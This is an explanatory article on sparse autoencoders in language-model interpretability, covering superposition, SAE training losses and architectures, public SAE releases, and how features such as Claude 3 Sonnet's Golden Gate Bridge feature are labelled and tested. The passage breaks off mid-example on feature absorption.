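# Sparse autoencoders: finding, amplifying and suppressing concepts inside AI models

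## What happens inside a language model, and why is it hard to read?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger AI model into parts a person can name, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "a bug in computer code". They can then strengthen or weaken one of these parts while the larger model runs and watch how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models compute their outputs. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these models use a design called the transformer.

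### From text to a running vector

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Inside the model there are only numbers. The model starts by looking up a fixed list of numbers, a vector, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process in a way that has stuck: each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. A layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from the streams of earlier tokens, so that the stream at "it" can pick up something from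 the stream at "bridge". The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole of a layer in two lines:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream before the layer adds to it. Since each layer only adds, the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, one more table of weights turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

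An activation is the set of numbers inside a model at one point while it processes a given input. The model's weights stay the same from one input to the next, but its activations change with every token. In the residual stream, an activation is a vector with 768 entries in GPT-2, 2,048 in Gemma-2b and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70b.

Elhage and colleagues point out that, because layers write to the stream by addition, information stays there until a later layer deletes it by adding its negative. They saw hints that some components do this, perhaps because the stream has limited room. An MLP typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 units have been able to write to the stream for each of its dimensions.

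### Why single neurons mislead

Those internal units are called neurons. Each MLP neuron multiplies every number in the stream by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by the function's output and adds the result to the stream.

The obvious way to try to read a model is to find out what each neuron responds to. This might work in the MLP, where the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately and so sets individual neurons apart. The residual stream has no such special axes. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated all the weights that touch it to match, the model's output would be identical, so there is no particular reason for a single entry of the stream, such as entry 417, to mean anything. For this reason, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage,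 Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" only where the architecture singles out individual axes.

Even in the MLP, most neurons don't stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A neuron in an older image-recognition model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A high value on the language model's neuron doesn't show which of the four kinds of text is present, and switching it off to suppress Korean will disturb the citations too. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found in its 2024 post *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* that each neuron is involved in many concepts and that each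 concept is also spread across many neurons.

Bricken and colleagues use a small example to explain why training produces neurons that respond to more than one feature. Suppose a text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each of which determines the next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three options. Its average error, on the logarithmic measure used to train language models, is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the error is ln 2, or 0.69. This error is lower, so training will favour the neuron that fires for two features.

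Neurons can also be polysemantic when a model has enough dimensions to give every concept its own perpendicular direction. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, so each neuron responds partly to several concepts. In that case, researchers can separate the concepts by looking for those directions instead of examining individual neurons.

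### Concepts as directions

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than the transformer. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that, with word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one fixed step led from male to female. The result was less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one popular set of word vectors scored 75% on the early analogy tests and under 30% on a larger one.

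The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to the activations of a whole network. Each concept has a direction, and an activation is approximately a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present:

activation ≈ (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

Researchers can measure a concept by taking the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. They can strengthen the concept by adding more of its direction to the activation.

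Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which says that every concept a network uses has this form, from a weak version, which says that some do. The strong version is false. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and represent numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak version has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because a failure for one concept in one model never rules out success elsewhere. A failure may also mean that researchers tested for the wrong concept. When researchers tried to read the board from a small model trained on the game Othello, simple linear detectors for "black" and "white" discs were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but linear detectors for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about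 right.

### More directions than dimensions

A model with a few thousand dimensions plainly deals in more than a few thousand concepts. If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, the room would run out at once, because a space of n dimensions holds only n such directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks get round the limit by using directions that are only almost perpendicular, and so store more features than they have dimensions. ("Feature" is the usual word for the thing stored; it will later get a narrower meaning, as one unit of an SAE.)

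Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a toy network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important features, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

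In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so each feature affects the readings of the others. If only feature A is present, with strength 1, taking dot products gives the correct reading of 1 for A, but also gives 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two features. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes the −0.81s, and the false readings of 0.31 are small enough to tolerate. But if A and C, the features on either side of B, are both present at strength 1, their vectors partly cancel. The readings for A and C fall to 0.19, while B, which is absent, gets a reading of 0.62. Researchers call this interference, and because of it, superposition works only when few features are present at a time.

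High-dimensional spaces have room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are usually within a degree or so of a right angle. Their overlap (the dot product of two vectors of length 1) is a sum of 4,096 tiny products, about half positive and half negative, which nearly cancel, leaving a typical overlap of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Large overlaps are so rare that one can draw roughly e^(dε²/4) random directions in d dimensions before any pair overlaps by more than ε. For 4,096 dimensions and a limit of 0.15, that is about ten billion directions, whereas at most 4,096 can be exactly perpendicular to one another.

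Adding dimensions makes room for far more directions. According to calculations in the LessWrong post *how much superposition is there*, ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions overlap less than 100,000 do in GPT-2's 768. Placing them carefully instead of randomly would barely reduce the overlap.

A model needs room for the directions, and its later layers must also be able to read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved how much width this takes. If there are m features, at most k are present at once, and a plain dot product has to recover each one, then a width proportional to k² × log m is enough and close to the minimum. The k is squared because interference adds up. With k features present, each may contribute only 1/k of the tolerable error, and halving the permitted overlap takes four times as many dimensions. Squaring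 the number of stored features therefore only doubles the required width, while doubling the number present at once quadruples it. Non-linear reading methods reduce the k² to about k, so a feature can be in the stream without being easy to read from it.

All this shows that superposition is possible and that toy networks use it, but Barez and colleagues state that its use in large language models remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, as the one-neuron example shows. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAEs do.

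### The mixing desk

The linear hypothesis treats an activation like the output of a recording studio's mixing desk. Each channel on the desk carries one sound, a slider sets its level, and the desk adds the channels into a single signal. In the model, the channels are concepts, the slider positions are their strengths, and the activation is the mix. Researchers have only the mix, so they use an SAE to work out the channels and slider positions. They can then move the sliders. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a feature for cats. Raising the feature's value, rebuilding the activation and putting it back into the model changes the response accordingly.

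The picture takes three things for granted, and none of them is safe.

- **Each concept has one slider.** The days of the week already break this rule, since a position on a circle takes two numbers. That may be a mild problem. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, argue that most methods could adapt to features with several dimensions so long as features still add and scale. It would be worse if a concept lay scattered over many sliders with other names on them.
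- **Moving one slider leaves the others alone.** Under superposition, directions overlap, so a push along one is a small push along many. The layers above are also non-linear, and their response to two changes together need not be the sum of their responses to each.
- **A slider at the bottom means silence.** Pulling it down removes one contribution at one point in the model. By then attention may have copied the same information to other tokens, and later layers may be able to work it out again from whatever else is in the stream.

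### Reading, amplifying and removing

People who talk about "finding the concept" in a model often conflate three different things. Reading a concept means telling from the activations whether it is present. Amplifying it means changing the activations so that the output shows more of it. Removing it means leaving no trace of it that the model can use.

Reading a concept's strength and changing it can require different directions. Garg and colleagues use the concepts "cat" and "happy"; the numbers here are made up. Suppose "cat" adds the vector (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 then has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Because the two vectors overlap, reading "cat" without interference from "happy" requires a vector perpendicular to "happy". The vector (1, −0.75) works, and its dot product with the activation is 2, the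 strength of "cat". Deleting everything in the activation that lies along this reading vector leaves (1.32, 1.76). The reading for "cat" is now zero, as intended, but the reading for "happy" has risen from 1 to 2.2. Subtracting 2 × (1, 0) instead would have removed "cat" and left "happy" at 1.

Removing a concept from a model is harder than amplifying it, because the model may represent the concept in several places. Changing one of them can be enough to make a model talk about bridges, but removing bridges means finding and suppressing them all. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, a chatbot's habit of declining harmful requests. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that pushes a model towards refusing or away from it, but the model may also represent refusal in other layers and in other forms. Testing the model's output doesn't prove that a concept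 is gone, since a model that fails to mention it may still do so when a question is worded differently. In 2024 Anthropic demonstrated amplification with a model that claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge, but the same post described removing "certain dangerous subject matter entirely" only as something that might be possible.

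## How does a sparse autoencoder split an activation into features?

Researchers train an SAE on a language model's activations alone, without labels for the concepts in the text. They run the model over a large amount of text and record the vectors at one chosen point, such as the residual stream halfway up the model. The SAE learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions out of a large set. Training the SAE does not change the language model. Afterwards, people look at the texts on which each direction was active and try to name the direction.

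### Encoder and decoder

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation and computes a strength for every feature. ("Feature" now has its narrower meaning, a unit of the SAE; some papers say "latent".) Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard formula, here in slightly simpler symbols:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

The activation is x, and e_i is feature i's vector of weights (one row of the encoder's weight table). The bias b_i is a number that shifts the result up or down. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A feature with strength zero is inactive on that token.

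The decoder then adds up the decoder directions, each scaled by its feature's strength:

x̂ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + b_dec

The result, x̂, is the reconstruction, and the difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. The vector b_dec is the same for every token, so the features only have to describe how an activation differs from that fixed starting point. The sum has the same form as the one in the linear representation hypothesis, but here training finds the directions, and there are usually many times more of them than the stream has dimensions.

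### An example in two dimensions

In this made-up example, the stream has two dimensions, the activation is x = (2.3, 1.6), and the SAE has three features and a decoder bias of zero.

| Feature | Encoder row | Bias | Before ReLU | Strength | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | −0.1 | 2.3 − 1.2 − 0.1 = 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−4/3, 1) | 0 | −3.07 + 1.6 = −1.47 | 0 | (0, 1) |
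| 3 | (0, 1.25) | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The reconstruction is 1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), and the error is (0.1, 0).

Directions 1 and 3 are the "cat" and "happy" directions from earlier, and feature 1's encoder row is the vector that detected "cat" without interference from "happy". This is why each feature has two vectors, one for detecting it and one for writing it back.

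The SAE could have described x differently. For instance, 2.3 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) gives x exactly, with features 1 and 2 active. If all three features may be active, there are infinitely many exact answers, because there are three unknown strengths and only two numbers to match. Bricken and colleagues point out that recovering a long list of strengths from a short vector is possible only because most of the strengths are zero, and that even then the exact problem is computationally hard. The loss determines which answer training favors.

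### The loss

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following number small, averaged over many activations:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f_1 |d_1| + f_2 |d_2| + …)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the strengths, and its weight λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy is traded for smaller strengths. In the example, all three decoder directions have length 1. With λ = 0.1, the slightly inaccurate description has a loss of 0.01 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 + 2) = 0.31. The exact description with features 1 and 2 has no error, but its penalty is 0.1 × (2.3 + 1.6) = 0.39, so training would favour the inaccurate one.

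The formula includes the lengths |d_i| so that an SAE can't lower the penalty just by rescaling its strengths and decoder vectors. If the loss penalised only the strengths, an SAE could divide every strength by ten and make every decoder vector ten times as long. In the example, the strengths would become 0.1, 0 and 0.2. The reconstruction would still be (2.2, 1.6), with the same two features active, but the penalty would drop from 0.3 to 0.03. Repeating this would make the penalty as small as you like without making anything sparser. Multiplying each strength by the length of its decoder vector keeps the penalty at 0.3. Bricken and colleagues had prevented the same rescaling by forcing every decoder vector to have length 1.

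Researchers call the sum of the strengths L1 and the number of active features L0. They want a low L0 because a description with 50 features is easier to read than one with 5,000. But training works by following slopes, and L0 has no slope to follow because a count stays the same under small changes and then jumps. Researchers therefore penalize L1 instead, which pushes every strength down a little, and the features that contribute least to the reconstruction reach zero. The right λ depends on the scale of the activations. Templeton and colleagues rescaled their activations so that the average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, and used λ = 5.

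### From photographs to language models

The idea is older than language models. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to learn a set of patterns and rebuild small patches of nature photographs from a few of them at a time. The patterns it learned were short edges at different positions and angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. They called the approach sparse coding. It belongs to a wider family of methods called dictionary learning, and people still call an SAE's set of decoder directions its dictionary.

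Classic dictionary learning runs a search for each new input to find the best feature strengths. An SAE replaces the search with one pass through the encoder, which is faster but cruder. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods but preferred the SAE, because it can handle billions of activations and because a more powerful search might recover features that the language model itself can't access. An SAE is built much like one of the model's MLP layers, so it should be about as good as those layers at recovering features.

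Two papers in the autumn of 2023 made the method popular. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied it to small open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues then applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They found that more training data made the features sharper. Nobody knew at that point whether the method would work on a model that people used in practice.

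### Three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested this in May 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is also smaller than the MLP layer, so training took less compute.

| Features | Dead at the end of training | Still working (approximate) |
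|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. For the largest SAE, that is fewer than one feature in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

They define a dead feature as one that was not active on any of 10 million sample tokens. A feature for something that turns up once in 50 million tokens would probably count as dead too. Features die because of the ReLU. If a feature's strength is zero on every input, small changes to its encoder row don't change the loss, so training stops changing the row. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for dead features and reset their encoder rows to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly.

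Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a more effective remedy in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They started each encoder row as a copy of the matching decoder direction and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Only 7% of the features were dead in the 16-million-feature SAE they trained on GPT-4, whereas they had seen up to 90% without countermeasures. Alibaba's Qwen team used the same loss term for the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), and almost all of them had a negligible number of dead features.

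Researchers make SAEs so large to reach rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues saw that the rarer a concept is, the larger an SAE generally has to be to have a feature for it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) generalizes this, proposing that as SAEs grow, they recover more of the underlying features, starting with the most common. Its predictions held for SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. These results go against the usual view that features in larger SAEs are unstable and tend to split into narrower ones.

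The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

### How much the reconstruction misses

"Variance explained" compares the SAE's error with that of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus the variance explained. It is calculated by dividing the SAE's mean squared error by the baseline's. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1.

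An SAE that explains 65% of the variance leaves a fraction of 0.35 unexplained. This fraction is a ratio of squared lengths, so the typical error vector is √0.35, or 59%, as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average. That is much larger than the error of (0.1, 0) in the example. Other SAEs do better, but their errors are still large. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an unexplained fraction of 0.23 for an SAE on the small open model Gemma 2 2B with about 38 features active per token, and 0.19 for one with about 76. Even at 0.19, the typical error is 44% as long as the typical distance from the average.

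These figures are hard to compare between releases because teams prepare the activations differently. For example, OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale each activation vector before encoding it. The Qwen team discarded vectors of extreme length, many of which came from the first token of a text.

Squared error also treats every direction in the residual stream as equally important, though some may affect the language model's predictions more than others. So researchers also replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model is running and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their 16-million-feature SAE, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. An older way of scoring the same test gives that SAE 98.2%. That score sets 0% at the performance of the model with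 its residual stream replaced by zeros, which damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well, so the comparison with computing power seems much more informative.

The two kinds of test can give different results. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models. Allowing more active features had little effect on the variance explained, but it generally improved the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the activation.

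It isn't clear how far the error could shrink. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to their results and got a substantially better fit when they assumed that part of the error would remain however large the SAE became. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that a sum of directions does not capture. The error can also hide concepts that the model uses, which matters when someone tries to suppress one.

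### Shrinkage

Part of the error comes from the penalty itself. In the example, x is exactly 1.1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8), so the correct strength for feature 1 is 1.1. Keep feature 3 at 2 and see what the loss does as feature 1 changes. At 1.1 there is no error and the loss is 0.31. At 1.05 the squared error is 0.0025, the penalty is 0.305, and the loss is 0.3075. So an SAE that reports 1.05 gets a better score than one that reports the truth. For a single decoder direction of length 1, the best strength is always λ/2 below the correct one. (The bias of −0.1 in the example takes off twice that.)

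The SAE systematically underestimates how strongly its features are present, which is called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this effect in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They found that ordinary SAEs' reconstructions are too short, and that the problem gets worse as λ rises. Scaling the strengths back up after training only partly fixes this, because the penalty also leads the SAE to learn slightly wrong directions.

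### Newer designs

The encoder determines which features are active and estimates how strong each one is. The sparsity penalty helps with the first task but makes the strength estimates less accurate, so most newer designs try to separate the two tasks.

The Gated SAE does this with two sets of encoder readings. One set turns each feature on or off, and the other measures its strength. The penalty applies only to the first set. In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, this design removed the shrinkage, and the SAEs needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. Each training step takes about 50% more computation.

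The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues drops the penalty. The encoder computes all its readings, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and the main loss is the squared error. Researchers can choose the number of active features directly instead of trying different values of λ. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a comma or the last word of a difficult proof. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed in 2024, applies the limit across a whole batch instead of to each token. If a batch has 1,000 tokens and k is 50, it keeps the 50,000 largest readings, so some tokens can have more than 50 active features and others fewer.

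JumpReLU, another design from Google DeepMind, gives each feature its own threshold. In the example, suppose the SAE receives the activation (0, 1), which is feature 2 alone at strength 1. Feature 2 correctly reads 1, but feature 3's encoder row also overlaps with this activation and reads 1.25, so the reconstruction is (0.75, 2). With an ordinary ReLU, the only way to bring feature 3 to zero here is to lower its bias by 1.25. That would also lower its reading on the original activation from 2, which was correct, to 0.75. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.3 sets the 1.25 to zero and leaves the 2 unchanged. However, feature 2 at a strength of just 1.1 would still push feature 3 over the threshold.

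The thresholds are hard to learn because moving one slightly changes nothing for almost any single activation, so training has no slope to follow. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) noticed that the average loss over many activations does have a slope, because a few readings always lie close enough to the threshold to cross it. They estimate the slope from those readings. This lets them penalise the number of active features, L0, directly instead of using L1, so the penalty no longer causes shrinkage. In effect, training raises a threshold when the readings near it reduce the squared error by less than λ each. In the example, switching off feature 1 would raise the squared error from 0.01 to 1.21, so a penalty of 0.1 per active feature would leave it on.

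On the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs at the same sparsity, and matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs. A few JumpReLU features are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be hard to interpret. McDougall and colleagues later eliminated these by adding a penalty on features that are active too often.

A large SAE can break a broad concept into many narrow features. Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are meant to prevent this. The features of an ordinary SAE are in no meaningful order, so Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed in 2025 to train several nested SAEs at once. The first 2,000 features, for example, have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do the first 8,000 and the whole set. This pushes the early features to represent broad concepts and lets the later ones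 specialise. Matryoshka training can be combined with any of the activation functions above. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page credits it with helping SAEs "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws", though McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem whether it fixes splitting.

This work has improved reconstructions more than it has improved the features. In a blind test, people rated features from Gated SAEs about as interpretable as those from ordinary ones; the small difference in favour of the Gated SAEs could have been chance. Features from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs were also about equally interpretable. McDougall and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Gated and JumpReLU designs, wrote in 2025 that they had become less excited about research into new architectures.

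### Which SAEs are open to everyone

Few groups can afford to train SAEs for every layer of a large model, so much of the research uses sets that others have published. These are the main ones in 2026:

- Gemma Scope 2, which Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) page dates to December 2025, covers Google's Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 features for every layer, and with up to a million for the residual stream at four layers of each model. They use JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, and there are versions for both the base models and the chat models. The original Gemma Scope, from 2024, covers Gemma 2.
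- Qwen-Scope, from May 2026, covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. It has TopK SAEs for the residual stream at every layer, with 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. All but one of the seven are base models, which have had no training as chatbots.
- Llama Scope, from 2024, covers every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,000 or 128,000 features per SAE.
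- Goodfire, an interpretability company, has published one SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. On average they have 91 and 121 features active.

Individual researchers have added smaller sets of SAEs. David Chanin released Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 4 in *Gemma 4 SAEs*, as well as SAEs for Qwen3.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B. Andy Arditi released BatchTopK SAEs for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Many of these sets are on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a feature, see the texts that activate it and try steering a model with it.

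All of these SAEs are for models whose weights are public. Anthropic keeps Claude 3 Sonnet proprietary and did not disclose its size. OpenAI published its SAEs for GPT-2 small, but for its 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4, it released only a tool for viewing the features.

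## How do researchers tell what a feature stands for, and can the labels be trusted?

Training gives each feature a number, an encoder row and a decoder direction, but no name. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet is number 31,164,353.

### From examples to a label

Researchers usually name a feature by running a large amount of text through the language model and the SAE, recording the feature's strength on every token, and reading the passages where it is strongest. Templeton and colleagues took their examples from the 20 texts that activated a feature most. For feature 31,164,353, the examples include a passage about a traveller who wants to reach the bridge before sunset, and a remark that people often compare another bridge to the Golden Gate because of its colour.

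A label guessed from a few passages can easily be too broad or too narrow, so researchers tested some labels by hand. One feature was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It stayed inactive when "rihgt" appeared in an English sentence, so it didn't represent typos in general. Division by zero and function calls with invalid inputs activated it too. The researchers concluded that it represents many kinds of errors in code, though they suspect that other features cover further kinds.

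Nobody can do this for millions of features, so researchers show the strongest examples to a language model and ask it for a description. They then need to know whether the description is any good. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three tests, each of which relies on a language model that sees the description:

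- In simulation, the model predicts the feature's strength on each token of a text, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths. This is expensive.
- In detection, the model picks out the texts that contain activating tokens.
- In fuzzing, someone has marked tokens in each text, sometimes the right ones and sometimes not, and the model picks out the texts with correct marks.

Templeton and colleagues also used a rubric, because abstract features don't correspond to a fixed set of words. They gave a feature's description and about 1,000 examples of text that activated it to Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, which scored each example from 0 to 3. A 0 means the feature is irrelevant to the whole context, and a 1 means the connection is vague or lies far from the activating text. A 2 means the feature is loosely related to that text, and a 3 means it "cleanly identifies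 the activating text". The researchers checked some of the scores themselves.

These methods start from a feature and look for its concept, but someone who wants to suppress a concept has to start from the concept and look for a feature. To do this, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features that were most active on the last token and had Claude 3 Sonnet describe them. A person then decided whether any description was specifically about the concept. A feature described as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely count as a Feynman feature, and one for mid-20th-century physicists in general would not.

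The most active features on a prompt may not be the ones that most affect the answer. Given "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", Claude should continue with "sad". Apart from features that respond to the start of the text, the three most active on average were one for wanting to be alone, one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", and one for the word "alone". But when the researchers set each active feature to zero, one at a time, the two with the largest effect on "sad" were the one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, which a search by activity alone could have missed.

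### Only the bridge, and every mention of it

Claude 3 Opus rated all the texts that strongly activated feature 31,164,353, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, as fitting its label well. The feature also responds to more than the words "Golden Gate". Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average strength of any feature on every sentence. It is also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

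The label fits the feature's weaker activations much less well, because these include responses to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Critics pointed out that, by Anthropic's own rubric, the label is irrelevant to the median text that activates the feature. On that view, the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" describes only the strongest activations.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their features are less specific when they activate weakly, and suggest several possible reasons. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence, or how central an example is to the concept. Overlapping directions might interfere with each other, the SAE might be separating the features badly, or the label might be slightly wrong. The team is not very worried, because the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and rounding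 weak activations down to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

This is a good answer when someone wants to turn the feature up, because that pushes it to the strengths where the label fits. It is less reassuring for turning the feature off everywhere, which also removes the weak activations that nobody has explained.

Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Suppose 1,000 passages mention the bridge, and a feature is active on 600 of them and on nothing else. Its specificity is perfect, but its sensitivity is only 60%. Claude would still give it the top score on the rubric, because Claude sees only passages where the feature is active. Switching the feature off to stop the model from using the concept would have no effect on the other 400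 passages.

Templeton and colleagues say they had more trouble measuring sensitivity. It requires a fair sample of texts about the concept, which is hard to produce, and a feature may stand for something narrower than its label. Their basic check for the bridge used the Wikipedia sentences, which are about the easiest cases there are. The check is therefore weak evidence that the feature would respond to a passing reference such as "that big red thing across the bay".

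### Splitting and absorption

Sensitivity can be low because other features cover part of the concept. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in the SAE with 1 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the SAE with 4 million, and eleven in the SAE with 34 million, each for something more specific. They call this feature splitting. A search that stops at the five strongest features on a prompt can't return all eleven. Related features tend to have similar decoder directions, so researchers can look for the rest among a feature's neighbours. The bridge feature's neighbours, for example, include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a San Francisco park.

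Splitting can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B had a feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants both can use both. To measure splitting, they train a simple classifier on the strength of the best single feature, then add a second, and see whether the classifier gets much better at recognising the letter. *Tree SAE* (2026), which repeats the test, counts a rise of more than 0.03 in the F1 score. (F1 combines specificity and sensitivity into one number, with 1 as a perfect score.)

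The other problem Chanin and colleagues found, which they named feature absorption, is worse because the feature looks fine. In another SAE for the same model, feature 6510 is active on tokens that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it is active on nearly all the "S" words but not on "short". The SAE has a separate feature, 1085, for variants of "short", and that feature also carries the information that the word starts with "S".

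The two-dimensional example from earlier shows why training produces it. Suppose feature 2, with decoder direction (0, 1), stands for "Siamese", and every text with "Siamese" also has "cat". A text about a Siamese cat, with each concept at strength 1, has the activation (1, 1). If the SAE keeps the concepts separate, both features are active at strength 1, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2. If feature 2's decoder direction is instead (0.71, 0.71), so that it contains some "cat", feature 2 alone rebuilds (1, 1) at strength 1.41, and the penalty falls to 0.14.

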